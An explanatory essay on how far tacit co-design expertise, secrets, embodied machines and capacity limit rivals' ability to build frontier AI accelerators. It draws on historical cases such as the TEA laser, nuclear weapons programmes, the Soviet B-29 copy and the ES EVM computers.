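# How Far Tacit Co-Design Expertise Limits the Spread of Frontier AI Computing

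## Tacit knowledge, co-design and what it takes to build AI computing power

AI accelerators are chips that do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best known. Developers of the strongest AI models need tens of thousands of leading accelerators or more, and frontier compute capability is the ability to obtain and run that many. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of what this capability requires. How easily others could do the same depends partly on know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make something work.

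Much of that know-how is public. Companies and universities publish papers on chip architecture, programmers release open-source compilers and libraries, and industry bodies issue standards for memory and networking. Anyone who buys an accelerator can take it apart. What would a rival still lack if it had all the published papers, open-source software and standards, and a leading accelerator to study?

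### Tacit and explicit knowledge

One common answer is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), a study of physicists trying to repeat one another's measurements, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Explicit knowledge can be passed to a stranger in words, drawings, formulas or code. A bread recipe, for example, specifies the flour, water and oven temperature for anyone who can read, but how the dough should feel after enough kneading is harder to put in print, and most bakers learned it beside someone who already knew.

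Collins's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody has written down yet and what nobody could write down. He gave several reasons why an honest expert with unlimited space might still leave something out. The expert and the learner may be watching different variables, so the expert doesn't think to mention something the learner doesn't think to ask about. Some things have to be pointed at or touched. An expert may do something important without noticing it, and people can do some things, such as speak their own language grammatically, without knowing how.

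Codification turns tacit knowledge into documents, software or standard equipment. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, writes that this takes work to agree on concepts and vocabulary, to produce what economists call the codebook, and to keep the codebook consistent as people add to it. Upkeep is hardest in a new activity whose contents have not settled. Accelerator design, where the hardware changes every year or two, fits that description fairly well.

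Scholars disagree about how far tacit knowledge can be codified. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) argues, in Kimble's retelling, that much of what observers call tacit is knowledge that a group once wrote down and then absorbed so well that its members no longer consult the text. Whether to write down the rest is, on this view, a matter of costs and benefits. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that readers need unwritten skill of their own to interpret any text. If Cowan and colleagues are right, a rival that has an accelerator to study could, with a large enough budget, turn most of the expertise it lacks into manuals, but if Polanyi is right, those manuals would help only engineers who already know most of the trade.

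The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that the makers of a home bread machine had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge in the machine and its manual. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that the people around it supply the rest. The machine still produces a loaf, so a machine can stand in for an expert without containing what the expert knew, as long as its users can fill in what is missing.

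### From a design to a training run

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026, is an example of a leading accelerator. Work on such a product begins with co-design, in which engineers plan the chip, memory, network, software and AI model together so that each takes account of the limits of the others. Many current models, for instance, use a "mixture of experts", which sends each fragment of text to a few specialised sub-networks. When those sub-networks sit on different GPUs, every GPU has to exchange data with every other, so the speed of the links between chips matters as much as the speed of the chips. Nvidia describes the whole product as seven chips engineered as a single system.

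Co-design engineers use simulations and analytical models to reason about chips that do not exist yet, and their employers commit billions of dollars years before anyone switches the hardware on. According to *Coco* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for these engineers, they repeatedly have to work out why a projected figure has changed and whether the explanation agrees with the team's intuition. They are checking the simulator's explicit output against knowledge that is mostly tacit.

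Chip designers turn the plan into a detailed layout with electronic design automation software, a field that American firms dominate, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They also need a process design kit, a set of files from the factory that describes how its transistors and wires behave. Design is expensive even before manufacturing begins. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the three months to 26 April, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

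TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the Rubin GPU on its 3-nanometre process. The figure names a process node, or manufacturing generation. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, suggest reading it like the "4G" and "5G" of mobile networks, since it no longer matches any dimension on the chip. A smaller number means denser circuits. Each GPU consists of two dies (pieces of silicon) with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, so manufacturers need repeated passes to make fine ones. Some chips come out defective, and the share that work, called the yield, strongly affects the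 cost of each working chip.

A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time without a matching supply of data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of vertically stacked memory chips right beside the processor, provides that supply. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read 22 terabytes a second from it. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, a report for the Korean outlet inews24, counts eight stacks per GPU and names SK hynix and Samsung as suppliers. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the binding constraints are memory and software, not arithmetic.

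The next step is packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. TSMC does this with a technique called CoWoS, and the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL are adding their own lines for Nvidia. The finished package sits on a substrate, a small, very dense circuit board from makers such as Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the systems. One rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia's NVLink connections let the GPUs work as a single accelerator. Nvidia says that removing the cables, hoses and fans from the trays that slide into the rack cut the assembly time for a tray from hours to one minute. This is a form of codification, since the tray's design replaces some of the skill technicians needed to route cables.

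Nvidia says more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries help make the product. They now produce over 1,000 racks a month, according to 박, or at least 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM. GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, took about 25,000 AI chips to train, according to Grunewald and Phenicie. One month of rack production has nearly three times as many chips, and each is far faster.

AI hardware needs a software stack, the layers of compilers, libraries and tools between an AI model and the chip. Nvidia's is CUDA. The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. The quality of the whole stack largely determines utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real workload achieves. Getting new machines running can take months of work, even for a close Nvidia partner. CoreWeave, which rents out AI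 computing, did months of joint engineering with Nvidia before it became the first cloud provider to get a Vera Rubin rack running and validate it. An AI developer can start a training run only after this work is done. In a training run, thousands of GPUs each do part of the calculation and keep exchanging results, often for weeks.

### Four gaps and a test

A rival can fail at any of these steps, and from outside every failure looks the same. At least four causes, all of which can occur in a bakery, can make a rival look unable to copy, and they call for different remedies.

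| What the rival lacks | In a bakery | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A secret | The recipe in the owner's safe | The document |
| Tacit knowledge | The feel of well-kneaded dough | The expert, working alongside |
| Knowledge built into a machine | An oven that nobody will sell to this baker | The machine |
| Money or capacity | Rent, flour, a second oven | The cash, and time to build |

The test is the right-hand column. Which gap closes if the rival gets the document, the expert, the machine or the cash?

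Process design kits are a clear case of secret rather than tacit knowledge, because they are files that a factory shares with customers under contract and few others. *CHIA* (2026), a project on AI agents for chip design, used open kits because researchers usually cannot feed proprietary data to public AI models. It reported that open kits do not always predict how a design will fare on an advanced process. A rival that obtained the proprietary files would have the missing figures the same day.

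Engineers have no such file for what they call "tribal knowledge". *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on the future of chip design, describes an industry that has long relied on this knowledge, which is spread across specialists in digital design, verification and other roles. The paper urges companies to encode it for AI tools, and warns that the tools will never recover what nobody encodes. Until companies do this, the remedy is for the two sides to work together for a while at one of their sites, as Collins described for laboratories.

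EUV lithography is the standard example of knowledge embodied in a machine. TSMC can print chips with ASML's equipment without knowing how to build it. Export rules bar Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, so they use DUV machines instead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, found that they have come close to 5-nanometre-class chips this way, but with bigger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times.

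Capacity shortages affect even firms that have all the knowledge they need. Nvidia has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, including prepayments for new packaging lines, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*. Kinsus has made substrates for years and still does not expect its extra capacity for Nvidia until the third quarter of 2028. Such deals also leave less capacity for other firms. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, found that Nvidia was reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain, so a competitor with equal skill and cash could still have to wait.

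An expert can pass on a secret as well as teach a skill, so an expert's success in closing a gap does not show that the gap was tacit. Collins includes "concealed knowledge" in his list of things that pass by personal contact, but sets it apart as a matter of logistics or deliberate concealment. The test therefore has to try the full document before the expert, and a gap is tacit only if the document fails to close it and the expert succeeds. Money is also hard to separate from other causes, because it can hire experts and buy machines wherever somebody is willing to sell. A shortage of money is a separate cause only when a rival cannot afford more of what it already knows how to get.

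Missing pieces also depend on one another. A chipmaker that lacks both EUV machines and engineers who can run them gains little from getting only one, so testing each item alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters. A more informative test is to imagine that the rival has everything except one item, and to ask how far short it falls and for how long. If the rival tries to build a missing machine itself, it needs the know-how of ASML and its suppliers, some of it secret and some tacit, and the same four questions apply to that know-how.

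Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Their figure multiplies the performance of each chip by the number of chips. Better designers, better machines or more factories would each narrow the gap, so the total alone cannot show how much of it comes from a lack of design expertise.

### Two views of the gap

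Some observers expect openness and motivated engineers to close the gap quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography tools by 2030 and has called this "just a matter of time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. A follower has the advantage of knowing that the technology can be built and roughly which route worked, and China also has heavy state support. Collins's work gives this view some support too. As scientists come to understand a procedure, they notice what they had been doing without thinking and can then pass it on without an in-person visit. Later, somebody packages the procedure as "turnkey" equipment, and the old skill is no longer needed. On this view, tacit knowledge is mostly knowledge that nobody has yet had a strong enough reason to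 write down, and a government cut off from its suppliers has a very strong reason to do so.

Others expect unwritten expertise to hold rivals back for many years. It sits in teams more than in individuals, it goes out of date, and leaders keep learning while followers are still documenting the previous generation. The lithography industry's long history gives this view some support. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, used ASML's history as a benchmark. ASML's progress took decades, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers and builds each EUV machine from more than 100,000 components. They forecast that China will reach commercial-scale EUV in the late 2030s and the most advanced type of DUV machine in the mid 2030s, though they allow that state support and the chance to learn from ASML's path could bring these dates forward.

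The two camps sometimes argue about different things. Low and colleagues forecast how long a machine takes to build, which depends on money, suppliers and trial and error as well as unwritten skill. Somala and Bye also doubt that Huawei will catch up by 2030, but mainly because export controls restrict its means of scaling up. Both forecasts could be right even if tacit knowledge plays only a minor part. Huang could also be right about the lithography tools, and Chinese factories could still need years to learn to make good chips with them. The narrower disagreement about tacit knowledge itself is over how much of the shortfall would remain if the rival had the documents, machines and money, and how quickly practice and hiring would then close it.

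## What studies of tacit knowledge found in laboratories and weapons programmes

Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge with the words "we can know more than we can tell." His interest in it was partly political. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, recounts that Polanyi feared state control of research and in 1940 helped to form a Society for the Freedom of Science. If the knowledge that made research work was personal, no government could take possession of it. Governments have since tried to do something close to this by copying weapons from stolen or shared plans. Before anyone looked for tacit knowledge in those attempts, a sociologist had watched physicists copy a laser.

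### Copying a laser

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful new gas laser, early in 1970. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built one or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because nobody could dispute whether a copy worked, since a good one could make the laboratory wall smoke. It was also small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

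Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken in somebody who had worked at one. Four of the twelve transfers of information that he mapped involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period. Visitors often had to go back because the first visit had not solved the problem. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the particulars but had never built the laser.

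He described one cause of failure decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Physicists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, so its inductance was too high and the laser would not fire. Physicists who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

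Experts could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which another laboratory could not manage. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

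Some of what the learners lacked was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to show that its authors have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Some physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. The study therefore does not quite test whether learners could have succeeded with a full document before turning to an expert, because no full document existed. A journal later printed unusually detailed instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers. One American university group set out to follow them and began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins published his study before he knew whether the group's laser worked. He also pointed out that he had chosen a new, experimental field, where unwritten skill would be easy to see.

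Collins's later study of sapphire comes closer to a clean test. Physicists in Moscow had reported since about 1980 that sapphire crystals vibrate for an extraordinarily long time once set ringing. Their measure of this, the quality factor, reached 400 million. No laboratory elsewhere got much past 50 million until a group in Glasgow passed 100 million in June 1999. By then the Glasgow physicists had spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague had twice spent a week with them. Much of what he taught them was patience, since he would keep making tiny changes for days after they would have accepted the figure. He also spent half as long pumping air out of the apparatus before each run, which left time for more runs. Collins attributed only part of the twenty-year delay to a shortage of tacit knowledge, because the Cold War had also kept the two communities apart.

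### Which kinds writing can remove

In a book of 2010, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it unwritten.

| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Example | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Somebody keeps it secret, or nobody realises that the reader needs it | The length of the laser's wire | A better document |
| Somatic | It lies in the body and brain, which cannot follow written rules fast enough | Balancing on a bicycle | Practice, or a machine that does the job |
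| Collective | It belongs to a group and changes as the group does | Cycling through city traffic | Time spent among the group |

Physicists can write equations for balancing a bicycle that a robot can use but a child learning to ride cannot. Cycling in traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers will expect and forgive, and no list of rules for this stays complete for long. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, explains that Collins places this collective knowledge in society and regards individuals as parasites on it.

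Taber adds that Collins counts the craft knowledge that holds up laboratories as collective. The laser and sapphire cases only partly support this. Collins could explain the trouble with the wire to a magazine in a few sentences, so that knowledge was relational, as was knowledge of the shorter pumping time. Knowing when a measurement is good enough to believe is a better candidate for collective knowledge, because it is a standard that a group of colleagues shares. A rival that obtains better documents can expect to close many relational gaps quickly but still lack these shared standards.

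### Copying as reinvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the study of tacit knowledge from lasers to nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff about how they worked and learned. MacKenzie reprinted the article in his book *Knowing Machines* (1996).

Their argument starts from the computer models that designers used. A modern American model ran to between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but its users still did not trust it on its own. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. Designers dealt with the remaining uncertainty by using judgement, by which they meant a feel for which parts of a model to believe and which small changes would matter. They acquired this judgement over years, by working beside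 senior colleagues and seeing how their own predictions fared in tests. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up. If judgement comes only from practice, then even a full set of plans leaves it out, and whoever receives the plans has to develop it afresh. Copying a weapon would then resemble inventing it again, because the work could take as long as it did the first time and the product might be different.

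The interviewees thought a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They estimated that the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s, and one put the peak, around 1976, at eighty. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if this group retired without successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented".

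The Soviet Union came nearest to copying a nuclear weapon from documents alone. In 1945 its bomb designers received a detailed description of the first American device from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They decided to copy it, though nobody on their team had worked there. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the amount of experimental work.

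Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists wrote a working manual, largely from memory. They could describe the finished product clearly but knew much less about how to make its parts. Early plans had allowed for fewer than 400 staff in all of atomic research, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000. Britain carried out its first test that year, five years after the programme began. The device was no longer a copy of the American one, partly because the team had changed the design to make it safer.

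Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in September 1952. Its staff with security clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few had designed a weapon. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Its first success came in March 1955.

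Each of these cases has another possible explanation. The Soviet and British teams had to wait for new industries to produce the bomb material, so the total time they took does not show how long the design work lasted, as MacKenzie acknowledges. Britain was also short of money, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Livermore could draw on existing American material, but its staff had set out not to repeat what Los Alamos had done, and untried designs fail more often. Many of the interviewees also opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for judgement was an argument against one, though colleagues who favoured a ban agreed that judgement was necessary.

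Some of the same history counts against the stronger version of the argument. The first test in every foreign programme seems to have worked, including those of France and China, neither of which appears to have had a designer from an earlier programme. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted both points and suggested that tacit knowledge matters most at the start of a programme. The record does support the more modest claim that good documents saved later teams much less work than their leaders had hoped.

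### How far a programme can get without it

From May 1964 to April 1967, Livermore's parent laboratory employed three physicists fresh from their doctorates to test whether newcomers could design a bomb from unclassified sources, according to Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment found that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that has published the declassified papers. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the three worked part-time, and a weapons designer told them at the end that their device would have worked.

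One of the physicists thought their great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing it could be done. A physicist told Collins much the same about an earlier type of laser, which took so much patience to start that anyone who doubted it would work would have given up.

Three novices thus did in three years of part-time work something that the professionals said took five or ten years to learn. But the professionals were working on advanced weapons with little margin for error, while the novices needed only a basic design and never had to manufacture it. The novices also had some guidance. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers worked out the result and sent it back. The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can produce a workable basic design, but little evidence about whether they could build one. This is consistent with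 what MacKenzie and Spinardi had claimed. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device made by people willing to take short cuts.

Dennis judged that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower". A programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. He did not estimate the length of the delay. This is one historian's reading of published accounts, largely of the cases that MacKenzie and Spinardi had used, so it does not count as separate confirmation.

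Other evidence shows how programmes make up for a shortage of tacit knowledge. Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) describes Iranian engineers who had plenty of information about centrifuges but still lost a number of them before tracing the fault to how technicians handled the parts. She estimates that learning this by trial and error, without a teacher, probably took weeks. She also found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign experts for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian programmes, and then brought them home. Skills from neighbouring fields also helped. Dennis notes that many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to solder and read circuit diagrams through amateur radio.

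Buying equipment proved a less reliable substitute. Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of the specialised machinery it needed from Western companies, but it still had no weapon after some fifteen years, when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also disabled an important reactor in 1981.

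Sometimes, however, a machine removes almost all need for a skill. Biologists use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) to make many copies of a stretch of DNA. In its early days, Dennis writes, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to operate it. PCR is a single procedure that many laboratories wanted to run in the same way, so a supplier could profit by working out the details once and selling the result. Iraq's engineers had to combine many machines for a purpose for which no supplier sold a complete system. Skills seem to be codified fastest when a task is stable and has many users, so in AI computing a standard kernel would be codified sooner than a newly designed rack.

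### From bombs to chips

Much of this applies to a country that wants to make its own accelerators. Its engineers can study incomplete documents but will have to rediscover some of what the documents omit. If they have designed phone chips, they already have considerable relevant experience.

Chipmaking has a different standard of success from laboratories and weapons programmes. A laser either fires or does not, and a bomb need only work, whatever it costs; governments have paid almost any price for one. Chips must be made by the million at a price somebody will pay. Missing know-how therefore tends to result in worse performance, such as low yield or poor utilisation, whereas in a laboratory it resulted in a laser that did not work. If two factories spend the same on each silicon wafer, but one gets 30 per cent working chips and the other gets 60, the first pays twice as much per working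 chip. A state can cover the extra cost with subsidies, but the first factory still gets only half as many working chips from the same machines.

Delay also matters more for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's first bomb was still a usable weapon even though it came four years after the American one. An accelerator that arrives four years late has to compete with chips at least two generations newer, and its makers may never catch up if the leader keeps learning at the same pace.

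Learning should be easier in the chip industry than in weapons laboratories, which have to teach their trade in secret. Nobody majors in nuclear weapons at college, as Gibson (2026) observes in *Transforming learning*, a Los Alamos publication, whereas universities teach chip design openly and engineers can change employers. Chip engineers also get far more feedback. Weapons designers could run only a limited number of tests, but a factory can measure every batch of wafers, and a programmer can rerun a kernel hundreds of times in a day. This practice requires equipment, however, so a factory that cannot buy enough machines to run at volume can take longer to build its skills.

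## Reverse engineering, from Soviet copies to the EUV machine

A rival that cannot get the documents or hire the experts may still get hold of the product. Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out its design or how its makers built it. Governments have tried it on bombers, computers and fighter aircraft, and Chinese laboratories are now trying it on the machines that print advanced chips.

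### What taking a product apart reveals

Engineers who reverse-engineer a chip start by X-raying the package to find out how the dies and memory stacks sit inside it. They dissolve the casing with acid, then strip the silicon one layer at a time and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software stitches the pictures together, and the engineers trace the wires from layer to layer until they have a circuit diagram. They chemically analyze a thin slice to identify the metals and insulators the factory used. Commercial laboratories do this routinely, often for patent disputes.

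To reverse engineer a machine, engineers photograph, number, measure and weigh its parts, test their materials and have a workshop make new ones. They also reassemble the original to check that they understand how it fits together. This gives them an accurate description of one finished object, but much less knowledge than its makers had.

| What the copier can measure | What the copier still has to find out |
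|---|---|
| The size of a part | How far the size can vary before the product fails |
| The materials in the finished product | The order, temperature and timing of the steps, and anything the maker used and then removed |
| The design that the makers chose | The designs they rejected, and why |
| A part from an outside supplier | How the supplier makes it and weeds out the bad ones |

A copier who measures a shaft at 20.003 millimetres cannot tell from the measurement alone whether the designer needed exactly that or would have accepted anything between 19.9 and 20.1. A copier who guesses wrong either pays for needless precision or builds something that fails. Some limits are very tight. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stand less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its low visibility to radar, according to Gilli and Gilli (2019) in *Why China Has Not Caught Up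 Yet*, an article on military imitation in *International Security*.

Even the original maker can forget how to make something. The United States needed to remake Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, after almost everyone who knew how to produce it had retired or left. Few records survived, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million, as Gilli and Gilli recount. Los Alamos later traced the trouble to the absence of an impurity that had been in the original raw material. Modern purification removed it, and nobody had known that it mattered.

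Stolen blueprints would help with some of this. But Mauro Gilli, who co-wrote the article, said in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that the designs may be out of date, may leave out how the parts go together, and may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider.

Someone who took an Nvidia GPU apart in this way could recover its layout, but a Chinese factory could not print it, because Nvidia drew the layout for the wire widths and transistor shapes of TSMC's process. The copier would have to redraw everything for a coarser process, which makes each block larger and slower, and then work out again how the blocks should fit together.

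### A copied bomber

Soviet engineers had a similar problem with sheet metal when they copied the American B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after bombing Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was neutral in the Pacific war, so it kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly and gave him about two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference.

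The B-29 had roughly 105,000 parts, and hundreds of Soviet factories and institutes worked on copying it. American mills rolled aluminium to thicknesses in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills worked in millimetres. Rounding up would have made the bomber too heavy and rounding down would have made it too weak, so Soviet engineers recalculated the strength of one part after another. The finished aircraft weighed only about one per cent more than the original. Instead of copying the engines and guns, the Soviets used engines from a bureau of their own that had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s, and replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon.

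The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and reached bomber units in 1949. Factories built about 850, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb. The copy clearly worked, but by then it was nearly out of date, because Soviet MiG-15 jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea and the United States was replacing its propeller bombers with the B-47 jet.

Tupolev then stopped copying and designed his own jet bomber, the Tu-16. It entered service in 1954, about three years after the B-47, whereas the Tu-4 had come five years after the B-29. Building the Tu-4 had forced Soviet factories to learn to make alloys, instruments and electrical equipment that were new to them, and Tupolev's later designs drew on this. British jet engines, which the Soviet Union bought in 1946, and German research also helped Soviet aviation, so copying the B-29 explains only part of this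 progress.

### A copied family of computers

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers, from small to large, that all ran the same programs. To make this possible, IBM separated the architecture (the instructions and data formats a programmer has to know) from the circuits that implemented it, and published the architecture in manuals. Engineers copying the System/360 could therefore design their own circuits, as long as these followed the published architecture.

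The Soviet government chose this route at the end of 1967, and several of its East European allies joined two years later. Soviet computers were incompatible with one another and had little software, whereas IBM's customers already had thousands of programs. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer, the BESM-6, opposed the decision. The new family was called the ES EVM, from the Russian for "unified system of electronic computers". Its engineers designed much of the hardware themselves, while its programmers adapted IBM's operating systems.

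The first ES EVM machines went into production in 1972, and the participating countries eventually built more than 15,000. They ran IBM software, which was the project's purpose, though disk drives and other peripherals had persistent problems. But IBM had announced System/370, the successor to System/360, in 1970, and the Soviet equivalent followed in about 1977.

| Product | American version in use | Soviet version in use | Lag |
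|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller bomber (B-29, Tu-4) | 1944 | 1949 | 5 years |
| Jet bomber (B-47, Tu-16, not a copy) | 1951 | 1954 | 3 years |
| System/360 and first ES EVM | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| System/370 and second ES EVM | 1971 | about 1977 | 6 years |

The computer makers remained roughly one generation behind, partly because they copied. As long as their customers depended on IBM's programs, the makers had to wait for IBM's next architecture before settling their own. Tupolev's customers did not depend on Boeing in this way. A chipmaker that promised to run Nvidia's CUDA programs unchanged would be closer to the computer makers' position.

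Soviet chip factories also lagged behind American ones, and a computer of original design would have used the same Soviet chips, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. The Elbrus, an original Soviet line that followed the BESM-6, reached users only around 1980. Continuing with original designs, as Lebedev wanted, might have given Soviet designers more practice in architecture, but it probably would not have produced faster machines in the 1970s.

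### The argument that copying no longer pays

Gilli and Gilli think imitation was easier in Stalin's time. They argue that an imitator saves time and money only if it has "absorptive capacity" and gets the innovator's know-how before the product is obsolete. Absorptive capacity means the laboratories, test sites, trained staff and past projects that let it use foreign designs. They claim that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet, and that this outweighs the spread of information through globalisation and computer espionage.

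They measure complexity partly by counting parts. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part might interfere with any other. Five hundred parts make about 125,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Nearly all the pairs are harmless, but somebody has to know which ones are not. Software has grown faster still, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

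According to Gilli and Gilli, the solutions to such problems come from long testing and tinkering, so they stay with the people who did the work, and no individual holds more than a small part of them. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so one defector could pass on very little. They word their claim more strongly than Collins, writing that tacit knowledge cannot be codified at all. Some of their examples concern machines more than skill. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union details of how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union better milling machines.

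They test the theory by comparing two rising powers. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and its speed and heavy guns made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its navy, had obstructed research on the turbines that drove the new ship. Germany still had a comparable ship within three to five years. By 1910 or 1911 German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and Krupp's six-inch armour was about as good as eight-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

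China had many more advantages when it set out to match the American F-22, a stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. Its engineers examined an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, and Russia, Israel and Western companies transferred technology to its aircraft industry. China also spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, roughly twenty years after work began, about as long as the F-22 took. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior, with flawed stealth, problems in its flight control software and underpowered engines. They put its price at $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. By those figures China saved 16 to 30 per cent, though their article gives 14 to 20.

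Germany and China started from different levels, which weakens the comparison. Krupp was already among the best steelmakers in the world, and good steel was much of what a battleship needed. China's aircraft factories had worked only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country that starts so far behind and takes the same twenty years as the leader has gained something by following, even if its copy is worse. The evidence on the J-20 was also thin, since the article relied on outside analysts and anonymous Chinese sources.

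Another of their tests concerns a country copying its own aircraft. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a 2017 study found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the purchase cost of the original fleet of 194. Gilli and Gilli treat this as the hardest case for their theory because nobody was better placed to make the copy. Some of that money would presumably have gone on new tooling and on finding suppliers again, neither of which is a matter of tacit knowledge.

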